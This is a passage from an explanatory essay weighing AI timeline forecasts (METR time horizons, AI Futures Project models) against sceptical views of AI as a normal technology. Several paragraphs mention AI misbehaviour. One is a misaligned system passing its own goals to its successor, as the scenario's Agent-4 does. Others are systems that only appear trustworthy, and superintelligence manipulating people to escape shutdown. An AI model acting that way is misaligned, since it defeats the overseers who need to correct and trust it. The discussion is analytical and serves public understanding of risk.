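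They also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about 40% to a *superexponential* curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The choice makes a large difference, even before the model adds anything for AI's help with research.

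| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | About 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

One threshold is eighty times the other, yet on the superexponential curve they are only eight months apart. As n grows, the total time for n doublings approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that ten ordinary ones would take. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start, regardless of its initial value or the threshold.

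The forecasters expected acceleration because moving from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, and because the measured trend had recently sped up. They also suggested, though they were unsure, that an AI as general as a human might eventually have no limit on its time horizon. Titotal found these reasons weak, arguing that long tasks could well be harder for language models to learn because there are fewer worked examples, and that a recent speed-up could just as easily mean a faster exponential or a temporary bump. The model also sped up both curves to account for AI's help with research, so even the "exponential" one was superexponential in practice.

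Titotal's main complaint was that the assumed shape of the curve affected the result more than the data did. A Reddit user had changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. With only 11 data points, nobody could tell which was better. METR's author later made a similar criticism of the AI Futures Project's next model, in which changing a single parameter that controlled the acceleration could move the date of automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

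The forecasters' preferred method was more elaborate but had a similar weakness. Its first step was to estimate when AI would match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks. According to the write-up, this estimate came from fitting a curve to past scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered by hand, which differed considerably from the fitted dates.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, though they thought titotal's alternative less plausible. They also defended using judgement, since nobody has measured several of the things that will determine the date. Their revised model gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of them by the end of 2027. Without built-in acceleration,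 that chance fell but stayed above 10%. Lifland withdrew one argument for acceleration that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion, and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's runs. His newer version of the model also treated the curve's 10% parameter as uncertain.

Titotal was right that the model couldn't support a precise date, and the model's detail made the forecast look more empirical than it was. But that doesn't make an early date very unlikely, because a forecaster who can't tell which curve is right has to give the fast one some probability, and how much is a matter of judgement.

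### How the dates have moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project introduced a new forecasting model and a new first milestone, the *Automated Coder*. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters first moved their dates later, then moved them earlier three times within a year.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
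|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases part of the first move on newly tested models, whose time horizons had continued to grow at the faster rate. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

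By August the group no longer treated time horizons as its main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named two "huge weaknesses" in relying on them: nobody knew what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and disagreement about superexponential growth could produce vastly different predictions. The second had been titotal's main objection. The group now preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the amount above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The amount above 1x would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

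This calculation is sensitive to the starting value, though it doesn't need a curve that becomes infinite. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound for current uplift, moves the date to about April 2030. Starting from the 4x that Anthropic employees had reported in a survey moves it to September 2027. The forecasters also tried extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, and found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

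The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. From that August on, the forecasts assumed development as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed AI down would not prove them wrong.

The November revision came after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. A company with one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They calculated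 that AI was already speeding up research as much as the 2025 scenario had projected for five months later. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that other measures had run at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but the model evidently lacked something important. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of it had given under a 4% chance to so much acceleration by November. One of the new estimates, a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, came from the same model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

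Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the danger is urgent but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Tadepalli objects that METR studied how far AI is automating AI research, while the argument for superintelligence also depends on the step after that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that in real work at OpenAI and Google, AI manages tasks about a hundred times shorter than the scenario's curve implies. The November forecast is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but not to plan as though the date were known.

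### Why haste could make the danger worse

If AI progress becomes very fast, developers may have too little time to find and fix flaws in their systems. Suppose a company's AI researchers make a year's worth of progress every month, and a proper safety test takes three months. By the end of the test, the company could have systems three years more advanced than the one it tested. If a rival is two months behind, the company loses its lead by waiting for the result. A company that considers the test essential might still cut it short, particularly if it thinks the rival is less careful, which is how Coxon explained Anthropic's decision to keep building.

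The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 rounds of a war game about this situation, and players have included researchers from the leading labs. The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China has stolen the coder's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. The exercise illustrates the pressure on both sides but can't show how real executives and officials would respond to it.

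The pressure matters most when AI systems are building their own successors. If a misaligned system does this work, it may pass on its flaws or deliberately give its successor goals that serve its own, as Agent-4 tries to do in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

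Automated researchers could also improve safety by working on alignment, and companies have a commercial reason to fix unreliable systems. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thinks that poor alignment could delay the automation of coding. A company can't hand over its work to systems it doesn't trust, so alignment problems that it notices would slow the race down. But a system that only appears trustworthy would cause no delay, and might end up doing the alignment research.

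The argument from haste therefore depends on how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself, and on how close competitors are to each other. It would apply to a sudden acceleration in 2040 as well as to one in 2027, although people would have had longer to prepare for the later one. Haste makes it more likely that nobody corrects a misaligned system in time, though it doesn't cause the misalignment.

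### The argument from stakes

Some people who doubt the early dates still think they are plausible enough to justify precautions. Williams expects AI progress to be slower and more uneven than the AI Futures Project does. But he knows of no conclusive argument against the faster forecast, and concludes that the possibility of such fast progress should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

People who don't expect a fire still insure their houses because the loss would be so large, and the same reasoning applies to human extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later. A precaution that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, and would be worth a great deal of money and delay. On this argument, a government can justify precautions without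 believing that catastrophe is likely or that 2027 is the right year.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would justify acting on any sufficiently dire story. Anyone can invent a way for humanity to die out, and it is hard to prove that its probability is below one in a million. At that probability, the expected loss is still 8,000 lives, and there is no limit to the number of such stories. Philosophers call the extreme version *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets his victim's wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. However unlikely he is to keep the promise, he can make the reward large enough to compensate.

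The reply is that the argument about AI doesn't depend on multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss. Hubinger put the probability above 10% within ten years, and people routinely pay to avoid much smaller risks. An invented story also has no more evidence for it than its opposite. If somebody claims that building a bridge will anger a god who then destroys the world, it is just as plausible that not building it would anger the god, so the two possibilities cancel out. The case for AI risk, by contrast, is supported by a proposed mechanism and measured trends, and some of the people who know the technology best accept it.

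This answers the objection only if the probability is more than minute. A critic such as Marcus, who thinks humans will not go extinct by 2030, can accept the reasoning about insurance but deny that it applies. The inputs also need scrutiny, because the loss is so large that carelessly estimating 1% instead of 0.01% raises the expected deaths from 800,000 to 80 million.

Even a substantial risk doesn't show which precaution to take. That choice should also take into account that a pause by the most careful companies could leave the lead to less careful ones, and that a long delay would postpone whatever medical and economic benefits AI brings. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events won't come by 2027, or if it fails when they come later. By that standard, the best near-term precautions would still be useful if superintelligence took another ten years.

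## The case against expecting catastrophe soon

Most serious sceptics accept that AI will keep improving. They doubt that better systems will transform the world within a few years, or that people will lose control of them. Some also think that warnings of extinction are themselves harmful, even when sincere.

### AI as a normal technology

The most detailed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

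Their case starts by distinguishing four things that people often group together as "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products, such as AI code editors, an example from Narayanan's slides. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. An invention can arrive suddenly while the later stages still take years.

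Electricity is the main precedent for expecting AI's effects to be delayed. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Hospitals have good reason for caution. The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed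 antibiotics for sepsis, and a doctor who has done so doesn't need the warning.

The two also describe a *capability-reliability gap*, the difference between what a system can do and what people can rely on it to do. Suppose an AI agent books business trips correctly 98 times out of 100. Each correct booking saves $10 of staff time, and each mistake costs $600. Over 100 trips the company saves $980 and loses $1,200, so it shouldn't let the agent work unsupervised, even if the agent performs impressively in a demonstration.

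Closing the gap usually takes experience in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could put them on the road to collect data. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the further delay that could arise if people don't want to be test subjects while developers fix a system's bugs.

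Kapoor and Narayanan argue, much as Grace does, that humans owe their power to technology and accumulated knowledge rather than to intelligence. People therefore don't need to be cleverer than an AI system to control it. They can audit it before relying on it, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and give it access only to what it needs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, stock markets got new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply and don't require anyone to understand the trading programs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this sort of supervision to take up a growing share of people's jobs.

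They also think AI's effects on society are too unpredictable for governments to prepare for one scenario, so they recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, whatever its source. A follow-up essay from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, contrasts this with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous technology out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the two estimate that restricting the best models would gain a few months at most. They would rather pay people to find security flaws, help hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully.

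The follow-up also concedes that slow diffusion is a weaker reason to doubt misuse than to doubt that AI will soon take over most jobs, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. The case for staying calm about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and on governments investing in resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the US government has done little of so far.

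### How fast AI has spread

The AI 2027 team replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that their opponents looked only at the most cautious ones. Their example is that doctors started using ChatGPT while hospitals were still deliberating over sepsis tools. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

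The AI 2027 scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside them before most other firms had adopted AI.

The reply also questions whether the world sets fixed limits on how fast AI can progress. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have taken so long to develop only because current AI learns inefficiently from experience. This is a fair answer about driving, but it works less well for drug trials, another of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, because even a more efficient learner has to wait for patients to respond to treatment.

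The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures such as auditing and monitoring are useful while AI is close to human level, mainly because they give people more time. It compares more capable systems to a hostile intelligence agency. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but an organisation facing professional spies also needs to know that its own staff are loyal, which for AI means knowing that the systems are aligned.

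The two sides therefore disagree about control largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Human forecasters have improved a great deal since the 1980s, thanks to better methods and teamwork. If AI became much better than people at persuasion, human supervisors would be a less reliable safeguard, which would weaken the case for control without alignment.

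The evidence available by late 2026 supports each side on a different point. AI still seemed to be spreading gradually through the wider economy. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk but accepts their economic argument. US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. However, a fall in hiring among young people or in a few occupations might not show up in national averages, which are also weak evidence about a change that has only just begun.

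High usage figures show that people find AI helpful, but not that they trust it to make important decisions alone. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has missed anything counts as a user, even though she still makes the decision.

Adoption inside the AI companies has been much closer to what the AI Futures Project expected. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that the company quickly put its own models to serious use. AI has also become more reliable at long software tasks. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long, and that Google had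 released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

The normal-technology argument depends heavily on deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. That is true of a biased hiring tool, but a company can deploy a system internally as soon as it is trained, and might use it to build the next one before any outsider can intervene. Slow diffusion through the economy offers little protection against a failure that starts inside the company.

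The thesis also describes only what Kapoor and Narayanan consider the median outcome, and they give no probabilities for it. Someone could agree that AI will most likely behave like a normal technology and still accept Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts much of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about benchmarks, reliability and slow diffusion, but thinks they understate AI's impact.

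### Right about direction, wrong about speed

The philosopher Dan Williams identifies three predictions that many of the people he criticises share: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Williams thinks these people are right about the direction of change but probably wrong about its speed and scale. He expects slower and more uneven progress, a less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual changes in society.

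Williams calls this "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce, or confidently announce that progress is about to stop. Williams has reason to be wary of such announcements. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. He is therefore more cautious than Newport, who says outright in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI.

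One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. The predictions describe what would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history, so they should start with a low probability. Evidence can then raise it. Suppose someone gives the predictions a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. She then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if they are true as if they are false. Her odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. She still thinks the predictions are probably wrong, but 17% is too high to ignore. Williams recommends roughly this combination of doubt and concern, although the numbers here are only illustrative.

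If Williams is right, catastrophe is both further off and less likely. Slower progress would leave more time for alignment research, and an AI that surpassed humans at mathematics but not at running organisations would be easier to resist.

Williams's judgment that the proponents are directionally correct applies only to the first step of the argument for catastrophe. None of the three predictions is that AI will be misaligned, so a person could accept all of them and still expect things to go well.

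### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Marcus thinks warnings about AI doom have made things worse. He argues that the main effect of a decade of them has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that the technology could kill everyone. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He also complains that the people issuing the warnings have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a proven solution.

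In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the extinction thesis serves mainly as an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from people's personal data. He adds that a speculative investment bubble has inflated the thesis further.

Even if both men are right about these effects, the warnings could still be true. A doctor's warning about an epidemic may enrich mask manufacturers, but that doesn't affect how dangerous the disease is. The distraction argument is better understood as advice about what people should discuss and fund, and it depends on whether attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms.

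*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a January 2025 analysis by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, finds little support for the claims that alarm about existential risk drove investment in AI or drew attention away from present problems. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Politicians also continued to address present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The analysis also cites 2023 work by Grunewald, which found that online searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had grown or held steady as existential risk became more prominent.

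This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out that interest in AI ethics would have grown even faster without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for instance over which technical safeguards to prioritise. They also aren't entirely neutral, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

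Kapoor and Narayanan, two prominent sceptics who used to work on AI ethics, once believed that existential risk was a distraction. In October 2024 they wrote that they had changed their minds, because concern about safety had made AI a political priority and so increased policymakers' attention to civil rights. Their change of mind carries some weight because they had no interest in defending predictions of superintelligence.

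Marcus's claim about money is harder to assess. Investors might well conclude that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity is also powerful enough to make them rich. But they also had good reason to invest because the products worked and were selling quickly, and Marcus gives no evidence that separates the two motives. His concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on why they invested. It would also matter to anyone who fears an AI takeover, because a few companies racing one another could make the decisive mistakes.

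Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments. One holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society should work on those and needn't devote much effort to superintelligence. They reply that almost any technological disaster involves human failings if traced back far enough, so the argument gives little guidance by itself. Someone would have to study the disasters in question to find out which failings matter most.

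The other argument is that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. They could decide not to build it, refuse to give it control of weapons or the economy, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think these opportunities are much less promising after superintelligence exists than before, because it might manipulate people or obtain resources without their help. The earlier opportunities are real, but competition between companies makes them harder to take.

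### Could anything prove the prediction wrong?

Another complaint is that no evidence could change a believer's mind. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the threat from advanced AI to attending somebody else's religious service, and says he often encounters "an unshakable belief in imagined threats". The complaint has some basis, because believers can call an AI misaligned if it misbehaves and say it is hiding its true goals if it behaves well. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone whenever someone builds it also sets no date, so it can't be disproved by a deadline passing.

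A prediction of extinction can be hard to test even when it has a date. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. If humanity survived, the first person would have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Survival would therefore favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, which is very weak evidence against the first.

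The steps leading to a catastrophe are much easier to test than the catastrophe itself. Suppose a believer gives a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives 20%. If it happens, the evidence favours the believer by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. Researchers can also test whether AI systems pursue unintended goals when their circumstances change, as the CoinRun experiment did on a small scale, and whether developers can detect a flaw that colleagues deliberately planted in a model.

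These tests count as evidence only if people update on both good and bad results. Anyone who becomes more worried when a system misbehaves should become at least slightly less worried when it passes the same test. Good behaviour may be weak evidence if the system could be pretending, but it is still some evidence if bad behaviour is strong evidence. The final step is the hardest to test, because nobody can safely find out how a system would behave once it was able to defeat everyone.

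The normal-technology thesis is similarly hard to test, because a gradual process without dates is compatible with a wide range of futures. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their central claim is weak enough to seem "almost tautological" to many readers. The AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get them to say when they expect transformative AI. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are more useful, because an AI system could clearly prove them wrong.

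The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. For AI, they say, forecasters have neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model, so their probabilities are personal judgements and a poor basis for weighing a policy's benefits and drawbacks. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the expected-death calculations behind the argument from stakes are of little use to policymakers.

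The AI Futures Project replies that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. It argues that forecasts of nuclear war are also uncertain, yet nobody treats that risk as zero. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also points out that in early 2020 some people thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to prepare for because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. One example can't show that speculative warnings are usually right, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim that it does.

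A probability with so little support shouldn't determine how many billions a government spends, but it can still justify spending something to find out more. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy. Although they doubt that recursive self-improvement will arrive suddenly, they want early-warning systems for it in case they are wrong.

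## What capability trends measure and how far they can be extended

Critics of the early dates say that METR's time horizon measures something much narrower than the ability to do people's jobs.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that checks the answer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts the task as two hours long.

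AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, without help, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR compares success rates with human times and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time at five-hour tasks.

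The logistic curve is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a set of mathematical problems, notes that the curve describes the results but doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems. A different formula gave much the same ranking of models.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from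 METR's contractors, who don't already know the project, so a two-hour task is what a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

### From 12 hours to a working month

The choice of starting date affected even the trend in the 2025 paper that gave the seven-month doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the accompanying blog post, reported that fitting the trend only to data from 2024 and 2025 would move the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

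The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite with more long tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

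METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Reaching it would take 27 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or 15 months if each doubling takes four months.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, though. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Extrapolating from the low end of that range gives very different dates than extrapolating from the high end.

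| Time horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If each takes seven months | If each takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months (January 2029) | 20 months (October 2027) |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months (May 2028) | 15 months (May 2027) |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months (November 2026) | 5 months (July 2026) |

Here the starting point makes a bigger difference than the doubling time, though forecasters argue mostly about the latter. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the same interval: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

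The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't solve. Only 19 of the software tasks were thought to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test can't show how far apart the strongest models are if they solve almost all of its tasks. METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because if four people each spend a week on one task, METR pays for nearly a month of work to get one data point.

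On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that need judgement. The open-ended tasks make measurement harder in a different way, because no program can check the answers and people have to grade them.

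The update allows a rough check on the projection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Nine months of growth from 12 hours would give 29 hours at the old rate and 57 hours with four-month doublings, and a 40-hour week falls between them. The comparison is loose because the 12-hour and one-week figures come from different sets of tasks and GPT-6 Astra was already in use before November. It suggests that growth continued and that 66 hours was too high a starting point for February.

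Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to extrapolate even a year ahead. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The reported time horizon of a working week is well above her first estimate and well below her second, though newer models may have done better.

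### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Many technologies improve along an S-curve, with growth that looks exponential at first, slows around the middle and then levels off at a ceiling. Early measurements can't reliably distinguish this from endless exponential growth. If n is the number of doubling times since the S-curve's midpoint, and K is the ceiling, the two curves are:

S-curve: K / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

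Exponential with the same early growth: K × 2ⁿ

The exponential is larger by a factor of 1 + 2ⁿ, which is only 2 at the midpoint, where n is zero. With a ceiling of 80 hours, the curves compare as follows.

| Doubling times from the midpoint | S-curve | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 9 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 |
| 1 before | 27 hours | 40 hours | 1.5 |
| At the midpoint | 40 hours | 80 hours | 2 |
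| 1 after | 53 hours | 160 hours | 3 |
| 3 after | 71 hours | 640 hours | 9 |

METR's error bars have usually extended from about half the estimate to about double it. An exponential and a logistic curve that match early on differ by only a factor of two at the logistic's midpoint, which is no more than the uncertainty in a single measurement. Earlier measurements help little because the curves were closer together then. But if a doubling takes four months, the curves differ by a factor of nine a year after the midpoint, which even a noisy test should detect.

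*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data on 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The simplest curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. It matched the time horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a model with a horizon of seconds counted as much as one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, which makes the fit depend almost entirely on the most recent models.

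Later models have overtaken that curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to that result must have a ceiling below five hours. In February 2026, even the lower bound of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was above that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves. One represents the underlying language model, and the other represents reasoning, the training that teaches it to work through a problem in writing before answering. As the first curve levelled off in late 2024, the second was rising steeply, so the product still looked roughly exponential. The model's forecast stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. Cotra calculated that the old trend would put time horizons somewhat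 below 20 hours at the end of 2026. A curve that flattened from July would be lower still, so the reported time horizon of a working week also counts against this forecast.

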